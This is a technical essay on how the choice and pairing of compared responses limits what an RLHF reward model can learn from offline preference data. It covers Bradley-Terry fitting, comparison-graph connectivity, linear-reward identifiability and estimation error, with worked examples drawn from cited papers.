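# How the distribution of compared responses limits what a reward model can learn from offline preference data

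## Preference data, reward models and the source of the compared responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. These judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the standard form of RLHF, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. The reward model scores each response to a prompt, and the developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

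Raters compare only a limited set of responses, often written by an earlier model. The model being trained writes new responses, which may resemble that set less as training continues. If nobody adds to the dataset after the first round of collection, what a reward model can learn from it depends heavily on which responses the dataset contains and which of them raters saw side by side.

### From a human choice to a trained policy

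OpenAI's InstructGPT is the usual example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method in three stages. First, contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning to produce the starting model, or reference policy. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.) Second, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so that nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. The team then trained a reward model with six billion parameters on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. Third, they used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the policy to raise its reward.

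Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward. The logistic function σ squeezes any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each response an even chance, a lead of one point gives the better response 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%. Fitting by maximum likelihood means picking the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice the developer minimises the log-loss

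loss(r) = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ the other one. Only differences enter. Add ten points to every response to a prompt and the loss stays where it was, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand: they shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula treats a human choice as partly random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about the source of this randomness that yields the formula. It assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator misjudges that value by some personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. These assumptions may not describe how people really choose,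 but people do disagree. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so nobody should expect a reward model to predict individual choices with close to 100% accuracy.

With the reward model r in hand, the developer trains the policy π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs from differing too much from the reward model's training data.

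*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on human choices with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The best policy for this objective has a known form, π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Solving for the reward gives β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses, so the developer can put the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly.

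### Where the compared responses come from

*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) calls the source of the responses the action-sampling distribution and writes it μ. Theory papers call a response an "action" or an "arm". The paper assumes a finite list of possible responses. Each record in the dataset consists of two responses, drawn independently from μ, and a noisy rater's choice between them. The distribution μ is the same for every record.

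When both responses in a comparison are sampled independently from μ, two rare responses are seldom paired. If μ produces each of two particular responses to a prompt 1% of the time, a rater will see them together in about one of every 5,000 comparisons for that prompt (2 × 0.01 × 0.01). This is why the dataset size in a theorem by Agnihotri and colleagues grows with the inverse square of the rarest response's probability. Real datasets hold a handful of comparisons per prompt, so most pairs of possible responses are never compared.

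In many datasets, the compared responses are not two independent draws from μ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, allow any joint distribution over the responses that a rater sees together. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons and define a comparison distribution, which gives how often each unordered pair of responses appears for each prompt, regardless of which response wins. When both responses are independent draws from μ, μ determines the comparison distribution. Otherwise μ alone does not determine it, because two datasets can contain the same responses but pair them differently.

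The simplest source is a single earlier model. In their analysis, Sun and colleagues assume that both responses are sampled from the language model that the developer wants to align. InstructGPT came close to this, with most of its comparison data coming from the supervised models and some from policies already trained with PPO. Other teams use a mixture. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of Reddit posts from the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the posters themselves. Human-written summaries add responses that the model might rarely or never produce.

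A developer can also select responses after sampling, by generating several, scoring them, and pairing the best with the worst. This makes the choice easy for raters, but it also means they almost never compare two middling responses or two good ones. Pukdee and colleagues mention two further designs. One uses separate "good" and "bad" generators, one for each side of the pair. The other pairs a rejected response with an edited version that is preferred, so a response may be compared only with its own revision.

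Here, offline data are collected once from a fixed source, while on-policy data are sampled from the policy being trained. Older papers can use these labels differently. Stiennon and colleagues describe their collection as offline because they sent comparisons to raters in large batches, but they alternated those batches with retraining, and some of the summaries came from the current policy. Under the stricter definition used here, their data were collected repeatedly and were partly on-policy. Data sampled from the reference policy are also a borderline case, because they are on-policy when training starts and become less so with every update.

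The source of the compared responses also determines how much protection the KL penalty gives. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not from the dataset. If the reference policy generated the compared responses, a policy that stays close to it also stays close to the data the reward model was fitted to. This is not guaranteed when a team fits its reward model to a public dataset of responses from other developers' models and then trains its own model.

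### What it would mean to recover the reward

Papers on this subject promise that preference data will "recover" the reward, and they mean at least three different things by it.

The strictest standard is that the data fix all reward differences exactly. A difference is identifiable if unlimited data from the given distribution would leave only one possible value for it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats a data source as a function that takes a reward function and returns what the learner observes. If two reward functions produce the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. The paper also treats the use of the reward, such as computing a best policy, as a function. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same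 result in that use. Exact recovery is therefore often unnecessary, but this depends on how the reward will be used, which can't be determined from the data.

A second meaning is that the estimated differences come within some error of the true ones. Whether they do depends on how the error is averaged. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and they measure the error in the weights using the feature differences between compared responses. If length is one of the features and both responses in every pair have the same length, an error in the weight on length, however large, does not affect this measure. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report the reward lost by the policy based on the estimate, which can stay large even as the measured error in the weights shrinks. Pukdee and colleagues address the same problem by defining the error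 over pairs drawn from a test distribution Q, which can differ from the source of the training data.

The weakest requirement for a learned reward is order consistency, which means that it scores the truly better of any two responses higher, even if it gets the size of the gap wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that this is what optimisation needs. Order consistency is enough for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the top-scoring one.

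A correct ranking is not quite enough for the KL-penalised objective above, because the best policy depends on exp( r / β ) and so on the size of the gaps between rewards. Suppose the reference policy writes three responses equally often, with β = 1 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The best policy writes the top response about 67% of the time. If the learned reward rates that response at 10 instead of 2, the ranking is unchanged, but the policy writes it more than 99.9% of the time. This matters little if the response really is the best one, though the policy's outputs become less varied. But a single misplaced response with a hugely inflated score does far more damage than one would expect from an accuracy figure, where it counts as one more wrong order.

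### Good on held-out pairs, bad on the policy's own

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons set aside before fitting. These normally come from the same distribution as the training pairs. High accuracy shows that the model predicts choices between responses like those in the training pairs, but a trained policy may produce different kinds of responses.

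Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with chatbot arenas, public contests that rank whole language models by human votes. One arena study had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 matches on average. A typical reward dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears only once. (InstructGPT's rankings compared each response with three to eight others.) One comparison gives very little information about a response's value, so the reward model has to estimate it from features the response shares with others. This works well for responses similar to those in the training data, but for less similar ones the score depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate.

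Suppose a summariser's preference dataset contains only summaries of 20 to 40 words, and raters always prefer the longer of two because it leaves less out. One reward function adds a point for every extra word, at any length. Another does the same up to 40 words and then subtracts points. Both give identical scores to every summary in the training and held-out pairs, so they have the same loss and accuracy. If the fitting happens to produce the first function and the KL penalty is weak, the policy will learn to write 200-word summaries, which readers dislike. More pairs from the same source would not prevent this, because raters would still never see a summary that long.

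Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so the test prompts came from people absent from the training data. They also tested how well the reward model predicts new raters' choices by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that differences between raters are not a major problem. But the responses in both tests came from the same sources as the training responses, so the results don't show how the reward model would score text from a policy whose outputs have become different from those responses.

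The summariser example resembles a real case. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summary ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), to limit the effect of length. Their trained policies still wrote longer summaries than the human ones. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to the human-written ones by about 5%, leaving it near 65% for the larger model. The reward model was nevertheless biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues warned that the comparisons came from "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries", and people judged the summaries to be worse when policies were optimised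 much harder against the reward model.

Dropping the reward model does not obviously avoid this problem. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) list generalisation to the policy's own unfamiliar responses as one of two approximations built into RLHF, and they credit DPO with addressing it. That seems to give DPO too much credit. DPO has no separate model to extrapolate badly, but the same pairs are still the only human choices behind the policy's probabilities for responses outside the dataset. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution compared with one trained on an explicit reward function.

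## Theory: which reward differences the comparisons can determine

Suppose that raters can compare each pair in a dataset any number of times, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The share of votes for y₁ over y₂ then settles at the true probability p, and inverting the logistic function turns p into a reward difference:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting with the usual log-loss recovers these differences if the class of reward functions is flexible enough. The best-fitting function then reproduces the true preference probability for essentially every pair in the comparison distribution, but the guarantee covers no other pairs. Unlimited data therefore give a developer the exact reward difference for each pair that raters compared. Anything else about the reward has to follow from those differences or from assumptions.

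The sizes of the differences come from the raters' inconsistency. Raters who never made a mistake would choose the better response every time, however much better it was, and the formula would return infinity. Skalse and colleagues find that choices with logistic noise carry more information than noiseless ones, which reveal only the order, but they warn that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where knowing the order is not enough to choose the best action. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. Error-free raters rank the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is better than the safe action on average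 only if the prize is 11.

### The free constant

Because the loss depends only on score differences, the comparisons cannot determine a constant c(x) added to the scores of all responses to a prompt x. Statisticians usually fix this constant by convention. For example, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, require the scores to sum to zero.

The constant is harmless for a policy that makes one choice per prompt, because it shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, it multiplies the weight of every response by exp( c(x) / β ), and this factor cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. But a developer can't use the scores to compare prompts. A score of 3 for an answer about tax law and 1 for a poem does not show that the model is better at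 tax law than at poetry. Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis extends to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix the constants relative to one another, but in standard RLHF raters compare only responses to the same prompt.

The constant matters when an agent can influence how many steps it takes. Knox and colleagues study raters who compare short segments of an agent's behaviour. Raters are usually assumed to judge a segment by the sum of its rewards, so a constant added to every step's reward cancels when both segments have the same number of steps. In one example, an agent in a grid world loses a point for each step until it reaches a goal. If it gains a point per step instead, the preference probabilities for equal-length segments stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues report that reward learning of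 this kind performed catastrophically in such grid worlds unless they added a fix for the problem. The problem disappears if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because the constant then adds the same total to each. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often make tasks run for a fixed number of steps.

Comparing segments of different lengths also removes the ambiguity. With a reward of minus one per step, a two-step segment totals −2 and a three-step segment −3, so raters pick the shorter one 73% of the time. With plus one per step, they pick the longer one 73% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if raters compare all possible fragments of behaviour, including a single step against no step, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur.

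This problem mostly doesn't affect language models for now. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision, and that, to their knowledge, preferences over multi-turn conversations have not yet entered training widely. The length of the response doesn't matter, because the reward model scores the whole response once. But if a developer fitted a reward model to single replies and then trained a policy on the sum of its scores over a conversation, a large positive constant in the scores would reward the policy for keeping the conversation going. The developer would also have to choose the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, because, as Knox and colleagues point out, single-step comparisons contain no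 information about it.

### A separate score for every response

Suppose each response to a single prompt has its own score, with no assumed relation between the scores. The comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge between any two that raters compare. The data determine every reward difference if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of edges links every pair of responses.

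One half of the proof assumes that the graph is connected, so there is a path between any two responses. The data give the reward difference across each edge of the path, and these differences add up to the reward difference between the two responses.

For the other half, suppose the graph is not connected. Then some group of responses has no edge to any response outside it, so each comparison is between two responses in the group or two outside it. If we add 5 points to every score in the group, the score difference in each compared pair stays the same, and so does its preference probability. But the difference between a response in the group and one outside it changes by 5, so the data can't determine that difference.

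Shah and colleagues use a more compact form of the argument. Suppose two sets of scores both fit the data, and let v be the difference between them, with one entry per response. They build a matrix L from the comparison graph, its Laplacian, which has the property

vᵀLv = sum over compared pairs of w_jk · (v_j − v_k)²

where w_jk is the fraction of comparisons that pit response j against response k. Both sets of scores give the same differences across every edge, so every term is zero and v takes the same value at both ends of each edge. On a connected graph, v therefore has a single value throughout, and the two sets of scores differ only by the free constant. The condition was already familiar when Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, called it "easy to verify" and assumed a connected graph from then on.

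A small example shows what a disconnected graph costs. A prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D. Raters choose A over B with probability 0.73 and C over D with probability 0.88, and they never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other. The data give r(A) − r(B) = 1 and r(C) − r(D) = 2. In the order A, B, C, D, the rewards

(1, 0, 2 + c, c)

fit these choices equally well for every value of c. Unlike the free constant, c affects the policy. Suppose the reference policy writes the four responses equally often and β = 1. With c = 0, the best policy writes C about 61% of the time. With c = −5, it writes A about 72% of the time and C about 1%. More votes on the same two pairs would not help to choose between these policies.

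Comparing one more pair is enough to determine c. If raters compare B with D repeatedly and choose D 73% of the time, then c = 1 and the rewards are (1, 0, 3, 1). They would therefore choose C over A 88% of the time, although nobody compared those two. A single vote on B and D would not be enough, because the share of votes determines the size of the reward difference.

By the same reasoning, with unlimited data, a chain of eight pairs would be enough to determine all the differences among nine responses, although InstructGPT used all 36 pairs. With a finite number of votes, errors can accumulate along the chain.

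### Independent and correlated pairs

If both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from μ, any two responses in the support of μ (the set of responses it produces with positive probability) will sometimes be compared, even if rarely. So every such pair has an edge, and the graph is connected. Agnihotri and colleagues' theorem on dataset size assumes that μ gives every possible response positive probability, which guarantees, if the draws are independent, that every possible pair is eventually compared.

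This guarantee doesn't hold when the responses in a pair are correlated. Suppose A, B, C and D each make up a quarter of the responses in a dataset. Independent draws would produce all six pairs. If a team only pairs A with B and C with D, μ is the same, but the data don't determine c.

Pairing each draft with its own revision has this effect on a larger scale. Suppose a team writes ten drafts for a prompt and raters compare each one only with its revision. All twenty responses appear in the data, but the graph splits into ten separate pairs, leaving nine undetermined constants besides the harmless one shared by all the responses. The team learns how much each revision improved its draft but not which of the ten revisions is best, which it would need to know to train a policy.

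Some correlated designs do give a connected graph. If separate "good" and "bad" generators write independently, two good responses are never compared with each other, but each is compared with every bad response, so one can find the difference between their rewards by subtraction. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the team automatically records the good generator's response as the winner, the Bradley-Terry reward of a response is the logarithm of the good generator's probability of writing it divided by the bad generator's. This reward measures how the generators differ, and whether it also measures quality depends on how well the team chose them. A response that only one generator can write has no finite reward, because it always wins or always loses.

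Even with independent draws, the graph is only certain to be connected in the limit of unlimited data. Estimating separate scores for N items takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N, according to a theoretical bound that Sun and colleagues cite, and reward datasets contain far fewer. When raters see only one pair of responses to a prompt, their choices determine only the reward difference between those two responses.

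A response outside the support of μ is a node with no edges. Its score does not enter the loss, so any value fits the data equally well. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an algorithm that starts from offline comparisons and then collects more. In the simplest setting, its candidates for the best action are those that won at least one offline comparison and those absent from the offline data. The absent actions stay on the list because the data contain no evidence against them, while actions that lost every comparison can be dropped.

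### Linear rewards

Practical reward models score a response from its features, so comparisons can affect the scores of responses that raters never saw. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the feature vector and θ is the vector of weights. Comparing two responses then reveals θ · d, where d is the difference between their feature vectors.

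The data determine the reward difference between two responses exactly when their feature difference lies in the span of the compared differences, meaning that it is a sum of multiples of them. Knowing θ · d for each compared difference d gives its value for every such sum. If the feature difference lies outside the span, some direction u is orthogonal to all the compared differences but not to this one. Adding a multiple of u to θ then changes no preference probability in the data, but it can give the two responses any reward difference. The connected-graph condition is the special case in which each response has its own feature.

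Features can make up for missing edges. Suppose the reward in the example above depends only on the number of correct facts, and that A, B, C and D contain 2, 1, 4 and 2 of them. A has one more correct fact than B and leads by one point, so each fact is worth one point. A and D have the same number of correct facts, so their rewards are equal and c must be 1. No rater compared responses across the two pairs, so the value of c comes from the assumption that only correct facts count and that each counts the same. If that assumption is wrong, these votes will not show it.

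In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ by (0, 1), so comparing them determines the second weight but gives no information about the first. The first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, like the free constant, so not knowing it does no harm while the policy chooses between these two responses. It matters for a third response with features (2, 0), whose reward differs from that of the (1, 0) response by the first weight.

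Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero so that they are identifiable. When each response has its own score, this only sets the zero point, but with general features it is a substantive assumption. In the example, it would make the first weight the negative of the second, which would determine how the third response ranks without any evidence from raters.

A more practical case is a dataset in which the longer response in each pair always contains more correct facts, at a rate of one extra fact per ten extra words. Suppose raters choose the response with ten more words and one more fact 73% of the time. The data then determine only that ten words and one fact are together worth one point. The reward function could give one point for the fact and none for the words, one point for the words and none for the fact, or two points for the fact and minus one for the words. If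 a policy adds thirty words of padding to a response, these three reward functions change its score by 0, +3 and −3 respectively.

Having raters compare responses of equal length and different accuracy could separate the two weights. The problem also arises only when the difference in the number of facts is exactly proportional to the difference in length across all pairs. If some pairs in the dataset had a different ratio, unlimited data would separate the weights, although a real dataset might do so poorly.

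### Scores for responses outside the data

Some developers freeze a pretrained language model and train only a final layer on human choices. The linear analysis fits this case well, with the model's internal representation of the text as the features. Once the compared pairs differ in as many independent directions as there are features, the data determine the reward for every text, even a string of random characters, up to a single shared constant. This result depends on the assumption that the reward is linear in those features for all texts.

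If the developer trains the whole network, as the InstructGPT team did, the class of possible reward functions is much larger and comes closer to allowing a separate score for each response. It is likely to contain many functions that agree on every compared pair and differ widely elsewhere. Training still picks one of them, and the architecture, pretrained weights and regularisation (penalties and training settings that favour some functions over others) determine how it scores responses outside the support. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about a reward learned in one environment and used in another. They say that if an agent can reach very different states in the two, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias (its tendency to prefer certain functions).

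In the padding example, the learned reward can depend on an arbitrary choice, the unit of length. A common form of regularisation favours weights whose squares have a small sum. If the developer measures length in tens of words, this splits the point equally between ten words and a fact, so thirty words of padding add 1.5 points. If the developer counts single words, ten words get 0.99 points and the fact gets 0.01, so the same padding adds almost 3. Both models fit every comparison perfectly. Pretraining may well guide the model better than this form of regularisation, since a network trained on a great deal of text may represent padding differently from content, but the comparisons can't be used to check whether it does.

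Extrapolation is justified when two conditions hold. First, the class must contain the true reward, or something close to it, for both the old and the new responses. Second, any two functions in the class that agree on all the compared pairs must also agree on the new responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure the second condition with a number called connectivity, which they define for any class of reward functions. It is zero if two functions in the class match on every compared pair but differ on the test distribution. For separate scores, it is above zero exactly when the graph is connected. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when the compared pairs never differ along some direction. Connectivity doesn't depend on the raters' votes, so a developer can calculate it before collecting any. A richer class is more likely to meet the first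 condition but less likely to meet the second, because the same comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined.

An offline dataset can't confirm the first condition for responses unlike those it contains. Developers need knowledge of the task or new comparisons that include such responses. How much they must assume depends on how the new responses differ from the old ones. Suppose raters have compared short and long answers, and separately polite and curt ones, but have never seen an answer that is both long and polite. Scoring one requires only the assumption that the effects of length and politeness add up. Scoring a 200-word summary from data on summaries of at most 40 words requires the much stronger assumption that a trend continues far beyond the observed range.

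## Theory: how large the estimation error is for a given dataset

Even when the comparison graph is connected, a finite number of votes leaves some error in the estimated rewards. The size of that error depends on which pairs raters voted on. For a single pair, if raters vote m times and choose the first response with true probability p, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about

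1 / √( m · p(1 − p) )

The standard error is smallest when the two responses are equally good, where it equals 2/√m for m votes. A hundred votes on an evenly matched pair give a standard error of 0.2 points. If one response is 3 points better, raters choose it 95% of the time, and the same hundred votes give a standard error of 0.47. A large gap is hard to measure because nearly all the votes go the same way, although it takes only a few votes to tell which response is better.

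### When a finite estimate exists

Maximum likelihood gives no finite score for a response that has won all its comparisons, because raising its score always makes the recorded votes more probable. The same can happen to a group of responses. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, C and D have each beaten the other once, and A and B have won every comparison with C and D. Every response has both won and lost, but raising the scores of A and B together still always improves the fit.

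A finite estimate exists exactly when, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beat one from the other group. The examples show why this condition is necessary. It is also sufficient. If we push the scores towards infinity in any direction that changes the differences between them, at least one of the responses whose scores rise fastest lost to a response outside that group. The predicted probability of that vote approaches zero, so the log-loss grows without limit. Since the log-loss is convex and grows in every such direction, it reaches its minimum at finite scores, which are unique up to adding the same constant to every score.

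A prompt with two responses and one vote never meets this condition, so a typical reward dataset gives no finite estimate if every response has its own score. A linear reward can also lack a finite estimate. If some weights rank every recorded winner above its loser, doubling them always improves the fit. Such weights exist whenever the feature differences of the compared pairs are linearly independent, which can easily happen if there are fewer comparisons than features. Developers still get finite scores because they stop training early or penalise large weights, but the scale of the scores then depends partly on when they stop or how strong the penalty is.

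The theorems avoid the problem by assuming a known limit on the rewards. Shah and colleagues require every true score to lie between −B and B, and search for the estimate only in that range. They show that this assumption is essential, because the worst-case error of any method can be arbitrarily large if B can be.

### The shape of the comparison graph

With more than two responses, the difference in reward between two of them can be estimated both directly and through intermediate responses. Squared standard errors add along a chain of compared pairs, like resistors in series, and combine across separate routes between the same two responses like resistors in parallel.

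A team with nine responses of equal quality and 3,600 votes to allocate could spread the votes over all 36 pairs, compare one central response with each of the others (a star), or compare each response only with its neighbours in a line (a chain).

| Design | Votes per compared pair | Largest standard error of any difference | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 pairs | 100 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Star, 8 pairs | 450 | 0.13 | 0.125 |
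| Chain, 8 pairs | 450 | 0.27 | 0.015 |

The estimated reward difference between neighbours in the chain has a standard error of 0.09, as small as in the full design. The standard error is 0.27 for the difference between the two ends, because that estimate accumulates the errors from eight pairs of neighbours.

The last column is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix L. Let v be the vector of errors in the estimated scores, shifted so that its entries sum to zero. Then vᵀLv is the average squared error in the reward difference over the recorded comparisons. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero because of the free constant. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the least that vᵀLv can be when the squared entries of v sum to one. It follows that

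sum of squared errors in the scores ≤ vᵀLv / λ₂

If λ₂ is small, some pattern of errors is large overall but barely changes the reward differences between compared responses. In the chain, that error changes gradually from one end to the other. If the graph is disconnected, λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite. With K responses, λ₂ is at most 2/(K − 1), and the design with all pairs reaches this maximum.

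Shah and colleagues use the Laplacian to find the minimax error, meaning the worst-case error of the best possible method. This error is proportional to K/n for n comparisons when measured by vᵀLv, whatever the shape of the graph. The shape does affect the minimax error when it is measured by the sum of squared errors in the scores. By that measure, maximum likelihood achieves an error of at most a constant times K/(λ₂n), and no method on any graph can do better than a constant times K²/n once n is large enough. The constants depend on B and on the noise in the votes.

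Comparing all pairs reaches the K²/n rate, but a team that can choose its pairs can reach the same rate with a star or an expander. An expander is a graph in which each response has only a few partners but no large group is nearly cut off from the rest. A chain does much worse, with an error between K³/n and K⁴/n. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the true error is proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues, divided by n. They prove this for raters who report the difference between two items as a noisy number instead of choosing one. If it also holds for choices, the chain's error grows as K³/n.

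They also ran simulations with scores drawn in six ways, some designed to be difficult for particular graphs. Averaged over 40 trials, the error was lowest for the star and the graph with all pairs, and highest for the chain and the barbell (two fully compared groups joined by a single pair).

A preference dataset that combines two sources of responses could form a barbell. Suppose a team compares ten human-written answers with one another, does the same for ten model-written answers, and links the two groups with a single pair of one human answer and one model answer. If each of the 91 pairs gets 100 votes and all the answers are equally good, the estimated reward differences within a group have a standard error of 0.09. For most pairs of answers from different groups, the standard error is 0.24, and these errors are largely shared because they all include the error from the bridging pair.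 If the votes on that pair happen to favour the model answer, the reward model will overrate all ten model answers relative to the human ones.

### Rare responses: a worked example

Suppose a prompt has three equally good responses, A, B and C, and a dataset contains 10,000 pairs with both responses drawn independently from μ = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The expected numbers are:

- A with B: 2 × 0.49 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 4,802 comparisons
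- A with C, and B with C: 2 × 0.49 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 196 comparisons each
- a response with itself: 4,806 draws, which carry no information

When rewards are equal, each vote adds ¼ to the statistical information about a difference, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total information. For A and C, the 196 direct votes contribute 49. The indirect comparison through B combines 196 votes on B and C with 4,802 on A and B, and adds 1/(1/49 + 1/1,200.5), or about 47. The total is about 96, which gives a standard error of about 0.10. For A and B, the direct votes contribute 1,200.5 and the indirect comparison through C adds 24.5, so the standard error is 1/√1,225, or about 0.029.

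For independent draws and equal rewards, this calculation simplifies to

squared standard error of r(j) − r(k) = (2/n) · ( 1/μ_j + 1/μ_k )

The rarer response in a pair accounts for most of the error. If C has probability 0.0002 and A and B share the rest equally, C appears in only about four comparisons with another response. The standard error for A and C is then √( 0.0002 × (2 + 5,000) ), or about 1.0, while the error for A and B stays at 0.028. An error of 1.0 is large because an interval of two standard errors on either side of zero covers win rates from 12% to 88%.

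The formula relies on a normal approximation that Zhu and colleagues state for large samples, and four comparisons are far too few for it. If C takes part in exactly four, its estimated score relative to the other two can take only about five values: minus infinity, −1.1, 0, 1.1 and plus infinity. The number of comparisons also varies between datasets, with C winning about two and losing about two on average. The chance that C has no wins or no losses, and therefore no finite maximum likelihood score, is roughly 2e⁻² − e⁻⁴, or 25%.

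The estimate is also most precise when the rewards are equal. If C has probability 0.02 but its reward is 3 points lower than those of A and B, the standard error of the estimated reward difference between C and A rises from 0.10 to 0.24.

### Does every pair need its own votes?

Agnihotri and colleagues ask how many comparisons it takes to identify the best response, which they call A*. In their Theorem 4.2 there are K possible responses, each with probability at least μ_min, and a rater who knows the true rewards but chooses noisily. The dataset then identifies A* with probability at least 1 − ε if its size N satisfies

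N > [ ln K + (k_max − 1) · ln ln K ] / ( μ_min² · ε )

Here k_max is the number of votes needed to settle the hardest pair. It is larger when two responses have similar rewards or when the rater is noisier. (For K = 2, ln ln K is negative and the formula breaks down, but the paper gives a separate result for that case.)

The squared μ_min comes from a step in the appendix. Finding the exact condition for identifying A* is intractable for a general μ, so the proof uses the sufficient condition that every pair of responses appears at least k_max times. The probability of drawing any particular pair is at least μ_min². The proof then follows the coupon-collector problem, the problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every item in a set. Finally, Markov's inequality turns the average number of draws into a guarantee and introduces the factor 1/ε.

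Two of these steps are looser than they need to be. First, only a pair of two rare responses can have a probability close to μ_min². In the example where C has probability 0.0002, the rarest pair of different responses has a probability of about 0.0002, but μ_min² is 0.00000004. With ε = 0.05, the first term of the theorem alone requires about 550 million comparisons, although about one million would bring the standard error for A and C down to 0.1. Second, Markov's inequality gives a loose bound here. A given pair is missing after N draws with probability at most (1 − μ_min²)^N, so about ln(K²/ε)/μ_min² draws are enough to see every pair once, and this number grows only logarithmically in 1/ε.

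Raters don't have to compare every pair of responses directly if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A has probability 0.98 and C and D have 0.01 each, with equal rewards and 10,000 draws. Raters compare C with D only about twice, and those two votes alone would give a standard error of 1.4 for the difference in reward between C and D. But raters also compare each of them with A about 196 times, and using all the data reduces the standard error to 0.2. Reaching 0.2 from direct votes alone would take 100 comparisons of C with D, and so about 500,000 draws. For a fixed standard error, the required dataset grows with 1/μ_min rather than 1/μ_min².

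This advantage depends on A being close to C and D in quality. If A is 5 points better, C and D each win only about 1.3 of their 196 comparisons with it. Those comparisons then provide little information about the difference between C and D, and direct comparisons between the two become valuable.

For close pairs, by contrast, the theorem's vote count seems too low. To derive k_max, Agnihotri and colleagues compute the probability of the data as if every vote on a pair had gone to the same response. With an even prior and a scaled reward gap of 0.1, their result for two responses requires 46 votes for 99% confidence. But at that gap raters choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, so the majority of 46 votes is right only about 63% of the time (counting a tie as half). Reaching 99% would take about 2,200 votes, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, whereas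 in their formula it grows with the inverse.

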